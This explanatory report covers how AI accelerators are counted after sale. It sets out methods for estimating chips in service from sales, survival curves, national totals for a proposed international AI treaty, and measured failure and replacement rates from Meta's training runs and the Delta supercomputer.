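# Resale, secondary markets and retirement of AI accelerators after first sale

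## What a sales record shows about an accelerator

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Developers use thousands of them at once to train a leading model, and more to run it for the public. Nvidia, an American company, sells the most. Its H100, which began shipping in late 2022, became the standard for comparing the others. Other accelerators include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and the Ascend chips made by China's Huawei. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data-center products in its quarter to October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier.

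Manufacturers mount an accelerator and its memory on a board, which is the unit that technicians replace when something breaks and that traders buy and sell. Boards go into a server, a complete computer with ordinary processors, power supplies, cooling and network connections. A typical H100 server holds eight accelerators. For Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed, the usual unit is a rack of 72 accelerators.

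Companies keep careful records of accelerator sales because investors and auditors require them. Later events, such as a board burning out, an owner replacing a working fleet, or a dealer shipping old servers abroad, appear only in scattered private records. Anyone who wants to know how many accelerators a country has today therefore has to start with sales and estimate what happened to the hardware afterward.

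### From designer to data center

A new Nvidia chip may go straight from the factory to the company that will use it, or to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo or HPE, which sells the finished machine. It may also go through one of a few large distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics), which supply many small resellers, who find the final user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes these channels as part of a study of how the United States could check where exported chips end up.

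Nvidia records revenue when control of a product passes to its direct customer, less an allowance for expected returns, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). If that customer is a server builder, the chip counts as sold while it is still in the builder's warehouse. Nvidia's revenue does not change when the builder sells the server to a distributor, or when a reseller later places it with a university.

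In the quarter to 26 April 2026, three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has to estimate the revenue that comes from companies further down the chain, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, so it knows only approximately who ends up with its chips.

Sales records show even less about where accelerators are. In its filing for the same quarter, Nvidia assigns $63.8 billion of revenue to the United States, $12.0 billion to Taiwan and $4.6 billion to China, including Hong Kong. It assigns revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters, and warns that the shipping location and the end customer may be somewhere else. If an American cloud company buys chips from Nvidia for a data center in Norway, the sale counts toward the American figure. The Chinese figure is also hard to interpret. Nvidia shipped no data-center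 chips of the Hopper generation (the H100's family) to China that quarter, so the $4.6 billion must be for other products or for goods that went elsewhere.

Some chips never appear as sales. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of finished and unfinished inventory at the end of January 2026. It also promises to repair or replace faulty products for one to three years and records the expected cost at the time of the original sale, so a replacement board reaches the customer without a new sale.

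Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip is not feasible because the trail runs through many countries and intermediaries. They also consider tracing a random sample through invoices, bills of lading and the receiving site's intake records. Once a foreign company owns the chips, they conclude, tracking them may be impractical without the cooperation of that company's government. American export filings total what has left the country but don't list what is now on a given site.

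### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia publishes dollars every quarter and units almost never. The best-documented public attempt to get from one to the other comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose method You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *Data on AI Chip Sales*, describe in detail. For each chip model and each quarter, the calculation is

units = (computing revenue × hardware share × model's share) ÷ average price

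You et al. take the revenue from Nvidia's accounts, assume that 95–99% of it is for hardware, and divide it among models using what executives tell investors. They take prices from press reports and analysts. The calculation is simpler for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, because its revenue is known. Sales of $4.6 billion in one quarter of 2025, at $10,000 to $13,000 each, come to between 354,000 and 460,000 chips. The high estimate is 30% above the low one only because the price is uncertain.

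Several inputs are usually uncertain, so the model draws a random value for each from its plausible range, repeats this many times, and reports the median with a 90% interval. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, the estimate for the first quarter of 2022 is about 148,000 chips, with a range of 113,000 to 191,000. Price is hard to estimate partly because buyers pay for different things. In one breakdown, a complete eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than its eight accelerators, so an analyst who divides chip revenue by a server price will count too few chips.

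One good outside check comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who disclosed that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The estimates by You and colleagues were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors nearly cancel in the total (6.84 million against 7 million), so the estimated split between generations may be less reliable than the total. The close match on Hopper is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the modelers had raised their price assumptions slightly with Huang's figure in mind.

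For other designers the evidence is thinner, and the method changes with it:

- **Google:** You and colleagues take the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, estimate Google's part of it, and divide by a price built up from manufacturing cost and profit margin.
- **AMD:** The calculation resembles Nvidia's, but AMD rarely separates accelerators from its other data-center chips, so even the revenue is partly a guess.
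- **Amazon:** Two large campuses hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. You and colleagues judge this to be roughly half of the total and settle on 2 to 3 million.
- **Huawei:** They choose among outside analysts, whose figures for 2025 run from 200,000 chips to about 800,000. They take the high end.

Chips differ in speed, so a simple count is a poor measure of their combined computing power. Epoch AI therefore also converts counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work, by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100e, and the 148,000 A100s of early 2022 equal about 47,000 H100e. The conversion uses theoretical speeds, and Epoch AI notes that real performance can differ.

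The database covers five chip designers, which supply the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Its data start in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the rest. The upper end of a typical interval around its estimates is about twice the lower end. The database counts chips delivered and ready for installation, does not subtract retired chips, and does not show whether chips are running. Installation can take weeks or months after delivery, and longer if the chips go to a server assembler first.

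A companion database divides the chips among owners. Epoch AI assigns rented capacity to the cloud company that owns the hardware, so most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use are listed under other companies. "China" means companies based in China that bought through official channels. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately and leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. As of early 2026, the project did not cover where the chips physically are, and many American-owned chips are outside the United States.

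### What can happen to a chip after the sale

Once sold, a chip is in service, idle or in storage, broken but repairable, or destroyed. A chip in service is installed and able to run work. An idle or stored chip may be a spare, part of a dealer's stock, or in a machine waiting for electricity. A destroyed chip has a fault beyond repair or has been shredded. The existing stock is every chip that has not been destroyed.

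An accelerator's owner and country can change independently, in any of these conditions. When one cloud company buys another, a working server can get a new owner without anyone unplugging it. A broken board can cross a border on its way to a repair workshop, and scrap is exported too.

In this invented example, a designer delivers 1,000 chips to a server builder in Taiwan. An American cloud company buys the finished servers for a data center in Norway. Over the next few years, some boards fail, the company replaces part of its fleet, and a broker (a dealer in used hardware) takes the old machines.

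| Event | In service | Idle or stored | Broken, repairable | Destroyed | Location of existing stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer delivers to server builder | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Taiwan 1,000 |
| Cloud company installs 960 and keeps 40 as spares | 960 | 40 | 0 | 0 | Norway 1,000 |
| 30 boards fail; technicians fit 30 spares | 960 | 10 | 30 | 0 | Norway 1,000 |
| Workshop repairs 12; owner scraps 18 | 960 | 22 | 0 | 18 | Norway 982 |
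| Cloud company retires 400 and sells them to a broker in Norway | 560 | 422 | 0 | 18 | Norway 982 |
| Broker sells 300 to a firm in Brazil, which installs them | 860 | 122 | 0 | 18 | Norway 682, Brazil 300 |

The designer's books change only in the top row. They show 1,000 chips sold to a Taiwanese customer, but Taiwan has none of them at the end. An ownership table that stops at the first user shows 1,000 American chips, but the American company still owns only 582 of them. The sales figure of 1,000 is close to the number of chips that still exist, 982, but 16% higher than the number in service.

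If the designer had replaced the 18 scrapped boards under warranty, 1,018 chips would have left the factory, but the existing stock would be back at 1,000 and the sales figure would be correct by coincidence.

Real failure and resale rates may be very different from these. But a chip has to be destroyed to drop out of the world total, while a single resale abroad makes the totals for two countries wrong.

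### Why governments would want the count

The demand for national totals comes from proposals to limit AI development by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty, with the United States and China as its leading parties. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and put those above 10²² under supervision. Nobody can see such a computation from outside the building, but the chips are easier to track because they are expensive, specialized and made in very few factories.

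Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments can rule out secret development if nearly all chips are accounted for and verifiably being used for something else. If a government opened its ten largest data centers to inspectors and they found only permitted work, that would prove nothing about chips kept elsewhere unless someone knew how many chips the country had.

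A declaration is a government's formal statement of the accelerators on its territory or under its control. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips with a capacity of more than 16 H100 equivalents, giving location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Other governments could then compare the declared total with shipment records, and the declaring country would have to explain any difference. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent, since its parties supplied inventories of their capital ships. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry of chips to the accounting that inspectors do for nuclear material. Accelerators are harder to track than warships or nuclear material because from a distance they look like any other computer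 equipment.

Even a small gap in the count could leave enough chips for a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, the 100 chips left in the Norwegian broker's warehouse could complete a forbidden 10²⁴ run in 16 weeks. Forty thousand chips, 1% of the Hoppers in Huang's disclosure, would need less than seven hours. These figures assume hardware running near its peak. Real training is slower, but a factor of two or three would hardly change the conclusion. The people who proposed the thresholds say they are guesses, and a looser limit would tolerate larger gaps. Scher and Thiergart think that if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, searching for the data centers might be enough.

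New chips are easier to track than those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking each new chip from fabrication to its installation in a controlled facility, which is practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates a packaging step that the most advanced accelerators require. Chips already sold had no such tracking. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that there were millions of these chips and knew of no central record of them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that current hardware lacks the mechanisms to report its own location and that these mostly cannot be added later, so the gap will last as long as the chips remain useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could perhaps still confirm the location and owner of many older chips after the fact. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges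 governments to start looking for existing stockpiles now, at home and abroad.

The parties would also have to agree on a unit. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. The two definitions give the same result for most chips, but not for some old ones. Epoch AI rates Google's TPU v3 at 0.06 of an H100 because it compares that chip's 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. Under the draft treaty's definition, the chip would be rated at about 0.12.

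A study of how much computing a country does today should count chips in service, because a stored chip can't compute until it has a server, power and a network. But a treaty has to allow for what a country could do next month. Stored chips can go back into a rack within weeks or months, possibly between two updates of the register, and a workshop can repair some of the broken ones. Scher and colleagues therefore treat broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as functional until officials certify their destruction. Under that rule, the Norwegian and Brazilian governments would together have to account for all 982 surviving chips, including the 122 not in use, and also for the 18 scrapped ones if the owner had kept no proof of their destruction.

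## Calculating chips in service from cumulative shipments

The Norwegian example needed a table with a row for every event. Nobody keeps such a table for the millions of chips that companies have bought, so an analyst has to work with yearly totals, adding each year's arrivals to the previous year's stock and subtracting the departures. This is best done for one country and one cohort at a time (a cohort is all the chips of one model first sold in the same period), because a chip's chance of leaving service depends on its age, and a single rate for a mixed fleet would hide that.

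### The stock equation

For one cohort in one country, the number of chips in service at the end of year t is

S(t) = S(t−1) + D + M − F − R − X

S(t−1) is the number a year earlier. The other letters stand for what happened during the year:

- **D (deliveries):** new chips that owners in the country switched on.
- **M (used imports):** second-hand chips that arrived from abroad and went to work.
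- **F (permanent losses):** chips that failed beyond repair.
- **R (retirements):** working or repairable chips that left service and are still idle in the country at the end of the year. Chips that come back out of storage count as negative R.
- **X (used exports):** chips that left service and went abroad.

This calculation can easily subtract the same chip twice. If a cloud company retires a server and a broker exports it the same year, its chips belong only in X. If the broker exports it in a later year, its chips belong in R, and the export doesn't change S because the chips were already subtracted.

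In the Norwegian example, technicians switched on 990 of the 1,000 chips, 960 at the start and later 30 spares. Of those 990, 18 failed permanently and 300 went to Brazil. Another 112 were idle in Norway, 100 with the broker and 12 as repaired boards on a shelf. That leaves 990 − 18 − 112 − 300 = 560 in service, as in the table. Brazil's M is 300, so the two countries together have 860 in service.

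If the broker had sold those 300 chips to a Norwegian university, Norway would have 860 chips in service and Brazil would have none. A resale within a country changes the chips' owner but not the national total, except during the weeks when the machines are unplugged.

The existing stock, which also includes idle and repairable chips, follows a shorter equation:

E(t) = E(t−1) + D + M − Z − X

Z is the number of chips destroyed, and D, M and X now cover every chip that crosses the border, whether or not it is put into service. This version omits R because a chip in a warehouse still exists. A government that had to declare its chips under the draft treaty would need this version.

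Both equations count chips. To get computing power, an analyst multiplies the number of chips in each cohort by the model's H100e rating and adds up the results. Converting at the end means that losing a fast chip reduces the total by more than losing a slow one.

### Survival curves

The trouble with the yearly equation is that hardly anyone publishes F or R. Analysts usually get around this by assuming a survival curve, s(a), which is the share of a cohort still in service a years after its first sale. The world's stock is then a sum over past deliveries:

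S(t) = Σ D(v) × s(t − v)

Here v is the year of sale, and the sum covers every year with sales. If companies put 100,000 chips into service three years ago and 90% of chips last that long, that cohort contributes 90,000 to the total.

This is complete for the world, because one country's used export is another's used import. A single country needs an extra term for trade:

S(t) = Σ D(v) × s(t − v) + Σ [M(v,u) − X(v,u)] × s(t − v) ÷ s(u − v)

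M(v,u) is the number of used chips first sold in year v that entered the country in year u, and X(v,u) is the number that left. The formula divides by the share of chips that survive to the age of transfer because a chip that arrives at age three has already survived three years. If 90% of chips reach age three and 37% reach age five, a country that imports 300 three-year-old chips should expect about 120 of them to remain in service two years later. This assumes that resold chips have the same survival rates as other chips, which may be wrong if the second owner runs them gently or has no spare parts.

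Economists have long measured national wealth in the same way. In 1951, Raymond Goldsmith described the perpetual inventory method, which adds up past investment in machines and buildings and subtracts whatever should have worn out by now. Statistical offices usually also mark down the value of assets as they age, but a chip count should leave that step out. Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson warns in an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily that AI chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value within three to four years. That drop may lead an owner to retire a chip, but until then the chip does the same calculations as when it was new.

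Researchers who study electronic waste use approximate annual sales and typical lifespans to estimate how many televisions or laptops people will throw away this year, rather than how many remain in use. The waste from one cohort is D(v) × [s(t − v − 1) − s(t − v)], where the bracketed term is the drop in the cohort's survival curve over the year. These models draw on decades of household surveys. Accelerators have sold in large numbers only since about 2023, so most cohorts haven't yet reached the ages at which the curve matters most.

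### Three possible curves

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at 3 to 6 years. It gives no survival curve, and several quite different curves would produce an average lifespan in the middle of that range.

The fixed-life model assumes that every chip works until age L and then leaves service. No real cohort does this, although the chips of a company that replaces whole halls of servers on a schedule come fairly close. If chips instead leave at a constant annual rate p, the share still in service at age a is s(a) = (1 − p)^a. A new chip is then as likely to leave as an old one, which suits losses from accidents and random breakdowns.

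The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of parts, is more flexible:

s(a) = exp[−(a/λ)^k]

λ is the age by which 63% of the chips have gone, and k sets the shape. With k = 1 the curve reduces to a constant loss rate. With k above 1 the risk rises with age, and with k below 1 it falls, as happens when a batch contains defective units that break early. Setting k = 4.5 and λ = 5 leaves 90% of chips in service at three years and 10% at six, which is one reasonable reading of Epoch AI's range.

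The last two rows of the table show the results for each curve, assuming sales have grown at a steady rate for a long time.

| | Fixed life of 4.5 years | Loss of 20% a year | Weibull (k = 4.5, λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service after 1 year | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| After 2 years | 100% | 64% | 98% |
| After 3 years | 100% | 51% | 90% |
| After 4 years | 100% | 41% | 69% |
| After 5 years | 0% | 33% | 37% |
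| After 6 years | 0% | 26% | 10% |
| Share of all chips ever sold that is in service, if sales grow 2.5-fold a year | 98% | 80% | 97% |
| The same, if sales grow 1.5-fold a year | 84% | 65% | 82% |

All three curves have an average life of about four and a half years, but their totals differ by up to 19 percentage points because most chips in a fast-growing fleet are young and the curves remove young chips at different rates. The fixed life and the Weibull curve remove few or no young chips, so their totals are close, whereas the constant rate removes a fifth of every cohort in its first year. To calculate the stock, an analyst therefore needs both an accurate average lifespan and the number of chips that leave service in the first year or two.

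A realistic survival curve would probably combine a low, steady failure rate with a wave of retirements at some later age. This means multiplying the survival curve for failures by the one for retirements.

### How much retirements change the world total

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals. It explains that deployments have grown so fast that retirements probably have little effect on the cumulative stock, and that many chips from 2023 or earlier are likely still in service.

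If annual sales have long grown by a factor of g each year, cumulative sales have grown at the same rate. Cumulative sales L years ago were therefore g^(−L) of today's total, so that fraction of all chips sold is now more than L years old.

| Age L | Share older than L, sales growing 2.5-fold a year | Growing 2-fold | Growing 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16% | 25% | 44% |
| 3 years | 6.4% | 12.5% | 30% |
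| 4 years | 2.6% | 6.3% | 20% |
| 6 years | 0.4% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, retiring every chip at three years old would remove 6.4% of the world's cumulative computing power, and retiring every chip at six years old would remove 0.4%. The true figures should be a little lower, because sales grew about sixfold in 2023, so there are fewer old chips than steady growth would have produced.

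Other Epoch AI figures suggest slightly different growth. In rounded numbers, the designers it covers sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025, out of about 20 million ever. Steady 2.5-fold annual growth would have put 12 million of those in 2025, so a factor closer to 2 may fit that year better. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports 2.6-fold growth in total capacity over a more recent year. These differences barely change the answer, since even with a factor of 2, a four-year life removes about 6% of cumulative shipments.

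Some critics in the AFP report, including the investor Michael Burry, expect AI chips to have much shorter lives of two or three years. A two-year life would remove 16% of the total at current growth. That is no longer negligible, but it is still less than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips companies bought.

Breakdowns matter more, since they also take young chips. Suppose that chips fail at a continuous rate h whatever their age. For every chip sold now, companies sold g^(−a) chips a years ago, of which e^(−ha) still work. Adding up over all ages gives

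share still in service = ln g ÷ (ln g + h)

The AFP report gives 9% as the annual failure rate in a study by Meta. If every failure is permanent, h = 0.094. About 91% of the chips shipped are then still in service if sales grow 2.5-fold a year, and 81% if they grow 1.5-fold. If the surviving chips also retire at exactly four years, the shares fall to 89% and 70%. Treating every failure as permanent surely overstates the losses, because technicians can repair some boards.

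Epoch AI is therefore right about the world's computing power for now, but only as long as sales keep growing. If sales had grown 2.5-fold a year and then went flat, the share of chips more than four years old would rise to 21% after four flat years and 44% after six. The correction for retired chips would become too large to ignore while the total was still rising.

The effect is "little" only as a percentage. In a stock of 20 million H100e, 2.6% is about 520,000, far more than a training run forbidden by the draft treaty would need.

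Epoch AI's data on Nvidia start in 2022, so a cumulative total for the end of 2026 excludes every chip about five years old or more. This works like a crude retirement rule. If chips last five years, the excluded chips are roughly the ones that would have been retired, but if chips last longer, the total omits some that are still running.

### Chips that have not started work

At current growth, delays in assembly and installation probably reduce the computing power in service more than retirement does. If these delays, which Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes, add up to two months, the chips sold in the last two months are not yet in service. With 2.5-fold annual growth, those chips make up 14% of the computing power ever sold, while retirement after four years would remove 2.6%. With 1.5-fold growth, they make up 6.5%, and retirement becomes the larger correction.

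Some chips wait much longer to be installed. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s, an H100 variant with more memory, were sitting in Hong Kong until they could go on to mainland China. A survival curve that starts on the day of sale would count nearly all of them as working. To avoid this, an analyst can start the curve on the day of installation or keep a separate line for delivered chips that aren't yet running. The existing stock needs no such adjustment, but the analyst still has to decide whether to include chips in Hong Kong in China's total.

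### Why the correction is larger for chips than for computing power

The growth figures so far measure computing power, which grows faster than the number of chips because each generation is faster than the last. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

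Epoch AI's conversions imply that a B200, the main early Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100e. It came out two years after the H100, so the speed of a leading Nvidia chip rose by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and new chips are 1.6 times as fast as the previous year's, the number of chips sold grows only about 1.6-fold a year. Chips more than four years old then make up 15% of all chips but account for 2.6% of the computing power.

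A rough check against Nvidia's accounts gives a similar picture. Its computing revenue from February 2022 to January 2023 was $11.3 billion. If all of that had come from A100s sold at $12,500 each, Nvidia would have sold about 900,000 chips, equal to some 290,000 H100e. Added to the 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells that Huang disclosed, these A100s would make up 11% of the chips but only 2.5% of the computing power. Scrapping all of them would barely change estimates of the world's AI capacity, but it would cut this chip count by about a ninth.

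### Countries that have stopped buying

Fast growth in purchases keeps the retired share of a country's chips small only while the country keeps buying. Suppose chips last L years, and a country's purchases grew by a factor of g each year until they stopped n years ago. For n up to L, the retired share of its cumulative purchases is g^(−(L−n)). With g = 2.5 and a four-year life, that share is 2.6% if the country is still buying, 16% if it stopped two years ago, 40% if it stopped three years ago, and 100% if it stopped four years ago.

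The assumed lifespan also matters for a single model once its sales end. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China to comply with American export rules, and the United States banned their export there in October 2023. By December 2026, all the chips that China bought legally before the ban were more than three years old, and the first, from late 2022, were about four. None of these chips would still be in service if chips last three years, but nearly all would be if they last six. Epoch AI's lifespan range therefore has a large effect on estimates of this part of China's stock, though it makes little difference to the world's total computing power.

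### Making national totals add up

When a used chip moves between countries, it must be subtracted from one country's total and added to the other's. The simplest way to do this is to estimate each flow once and use the same number for both countries. If T(i,j) is the number of used chips that move from country i to country j in a year, country i's exports are the sum of T(i,j) over all destinations j, and country j's imports are the sum over all origins i. World imports then equal world exports, apart from chips still in transit at the end of the year, and the national stocks add up to the world stock.

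Calculating each country's total from its own trade records can count the same chips twice. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst who used Malaysian records for Malaysia and Chinese records for China would count $3.2 billion of servers in both countries. If these were all AI servers, at about $35,000 per accelerator, they would contain about 90,000 chips. Smuggling could explain the gap, but customs records also often differ for innocent reasons, such as an office recording where goods were made instead of where they last came from.

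Double counting can go unnoticed for some time even in a careful database. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that its ownership figures counted the cloud company Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because Epoch AI had not subtracted them from the "Other" category. This inflated the total by around 1 million H100e, about 5%, until Epoch AI corrected the figures in April 2026 to agree with its separate sales total. Counting the same chips in two countries would inflate a total in the same way. National estimates need a similar check, since their sum can't exceed the number of chips that companies have delivered.

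Rented chips can also be counted twice. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply at about 2.8 million H100e by adding together legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. The total is a reasonable measure of what Chinese developers can use, but a table that combined it with other countries' chips counted by location would include the rented chips twice.

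Exports also change the two countries' totals by different percentages. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If American owners sold 1% of their share to buyers in a country that held 1% of the world's computing power, the American total would fall by 1% and the buying country's total would rise by 72%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, about 3% of the world total but roughly a third of China's. Those chips were already in the sales figures under their first buyers, so adding them to China without removing them elsewhere would overstate the world total by 660,000 H100e.

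### When a chip is missing from its first site

The equations need separate numbers for losses, retirements and exports, but at best an outsider can usually observe only that a site has fewer chips than its owner bought.

Bloomberg reported one large gap of this kind, which Epoch AI uses in its smuggling estimate. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 among alleged diversions, but its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. The allegation may be right. The two counts cannot settle the matter, because

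missing = scrapped + stored + moved within the country + moved abroad

and there are four unknowns in one equation. To see how much depends on the answer, suppose that all the sites were in one host country and that a single explanation covered the entire gap. The stocks, in thousands of chips, would be as follows.

| Explanation for the missing 50,000 | Host country, in service | Host country, existing stock | World, in service | World, existing stock |
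|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapped | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Stored in the host country | 86 | 136 | 86 | 136 |
| Running elsewhere in the host country | 136 | 136 | 136 | 136 |
| Running abroad | 86 | 86 | 136 | 136 |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. Several different histories produce the same observation, so collecting more observations of the same type doesn't help. Nvidia could catalog those sites every month and still not know where the other chips were. Separating the explanations would take a different kind of evidence, such as a recycler's record of destroyed serial numbers, a visit to a warehouse, or the discovery of the same boards in another country.

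Survival curves also count resold chips as retired if they are fitted to the first owner's records. Suppose a cloud company replaces all its chips after four years, scrapping half and selling the other half abroad. Its asset register would show every chip leaving at four years, so a curve fitted to it would treat them all as retired at that age, including the half still running under new owners.

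## How often accelerators fail for good

The stock equation subtracts F, the number of chips that fail beyond repair during the year. Operators publish a good deal about failures, but nearly all of it concerns events far more common than permanent failure.

The most common problem is an error, a fault that the chip or its software records in a log. For instance, a cosmic ray may flip a bit in memory, and the chip may correct it without anyone noticing. A serious error can stop the running program, which is called a job interruption. If the fault keeps coming back, technicians may swap the board for a spare. The removed board is a permanent loss, and reduces the existing stock, only if nobody repairs it.

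An interruption often leaves the hardware usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training jobs quickly, cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a smaller study of 256 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes), restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. Some of the failures that a restart can't fix need only a reset.

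Counting every interruption as a lost accelerator greatly overstates permanent failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or some 17,500 a year, which is more than one for every six GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, which would be 24–60% a year. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor, so they can't all have been permanent.

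### Where the 9% figure comes from

The 9% annual failure rate in the AFP report almost certainly comes from a table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 language models. Meta trained the largest of them on 16,384 H100s, the exact count in Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times, 47 of them for planned maintenance. Of the other 419 interruptions, Meta attributed 148 to a faulty GPU and 72 to the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. The annual rate follows in two steps:

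(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 = 1.34% in 54 days

1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1% a year

The table gives the 148 interruptions as 30.1% of the unexpected ones, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts add up to exactly 419, so the error must be in the percentage. The paper's total for all GPU problems, 58.7%, includes this error and should be 64%. The 9% is calculated only from the counts, so the error doesn't affect it.

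The arithmetic is sound, but the result is nine interruptions a year per 100 GPUs, not nine dead GPUs. One bad board that stopped the job three times before someone removed it would count three times. Meta doesn't report what happened to the boards. Getting the job running again required significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, but staff may have removed many boards afterward. The table could also miss some dead boards, such as any that failed in tests before the job began.

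Meta has since published similar data for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 if its servers held eight GPUs each. Faulty GPU computing, once the leading cause, had fallen to 7.4% of interruptions, and memory had become the leading cause at 22.9%. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the calculation that gave 9.1% for Llama 3 gives 3.2% for this job.

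Some of that improvement may not come from longer-lived hardware. Meta credits both fixes for particular faults and its "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". If staff remove a suspect board after its first fault, it can't interrupt the job again, so interruptions fall even if just as many boards break. Faults may also have been classified differently. Faults in PCIe devices, the components that plug into a server's main data connection, went from negligible to 18% of interruptions, and counting them as GPU failures would raise the 3.2% to about 5%. Meta (2025) had already warned in *How Meta Keeps Its AI Hardware Reliable* that engineers can attribute failures to the wrong component.

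### Six replacements on Delta

The best published count of replaced boards comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 895 days of Delta's 448 A100s and 146 days of its 608 H100s, a combined 11.7 million GPU-hours.

| | A100s | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the memory-management unit (faulty user programs can also cause these) | 8,863 | 1,737 |
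| Errors in the GPU system processor, a helper processor on the board | 3,857 | 3 |
| Errors in the links between GPUs | 1,922 | 0 |
| Errors in communication with the power controller | 77 | 0 |
| GPU lost contact with the server | 10 | 0 |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| Events during recovery from memory errors | 58 | 57 |
| All critical errors and recovery events | 14,821 | 1,821 |
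| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| GPUs replaced, as an annual rate | 0.4% | 0.8% |

More than 16,000 logged events led to six replacements. The annual rates are replacements divided by GPUs, scaled to a year: 4 ÷ 448 × 365 ÷ 895 for the A100s, and 2 ÷ 608 × 365 ÷ 146 for the H100s. Cui and colleagues don't report whether anyone later repaired the six boards, so the number of permanent losses could be lower.

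The four A100s would no longer start. The two H100s had memory faults. This fits the wider pattern on Delta, where an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every 10 years of operation and an A100 about once every 32. Both models can replace a damaged row of memory with a spare. The H100 has 2.4 times as much memory as Delta's A100s but the same number of spare rows, 512, and row replacement failed eight times.

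Six replacements are too few to give a precise rate. If failures occur at random, the A100 data are consistent with any true rate from about 0.1% to 0.9% a year, and the H100 data with any rate from 0.1% to 3%. Delta's GPUs also run under mild conditions. Liquid cooling kept them at about 40°C on average, and they were busy only 51% (A100s) or 41% (H100s) of the time. A company training a large model, by contrast, tries to keep its GPUs busy around the clock.

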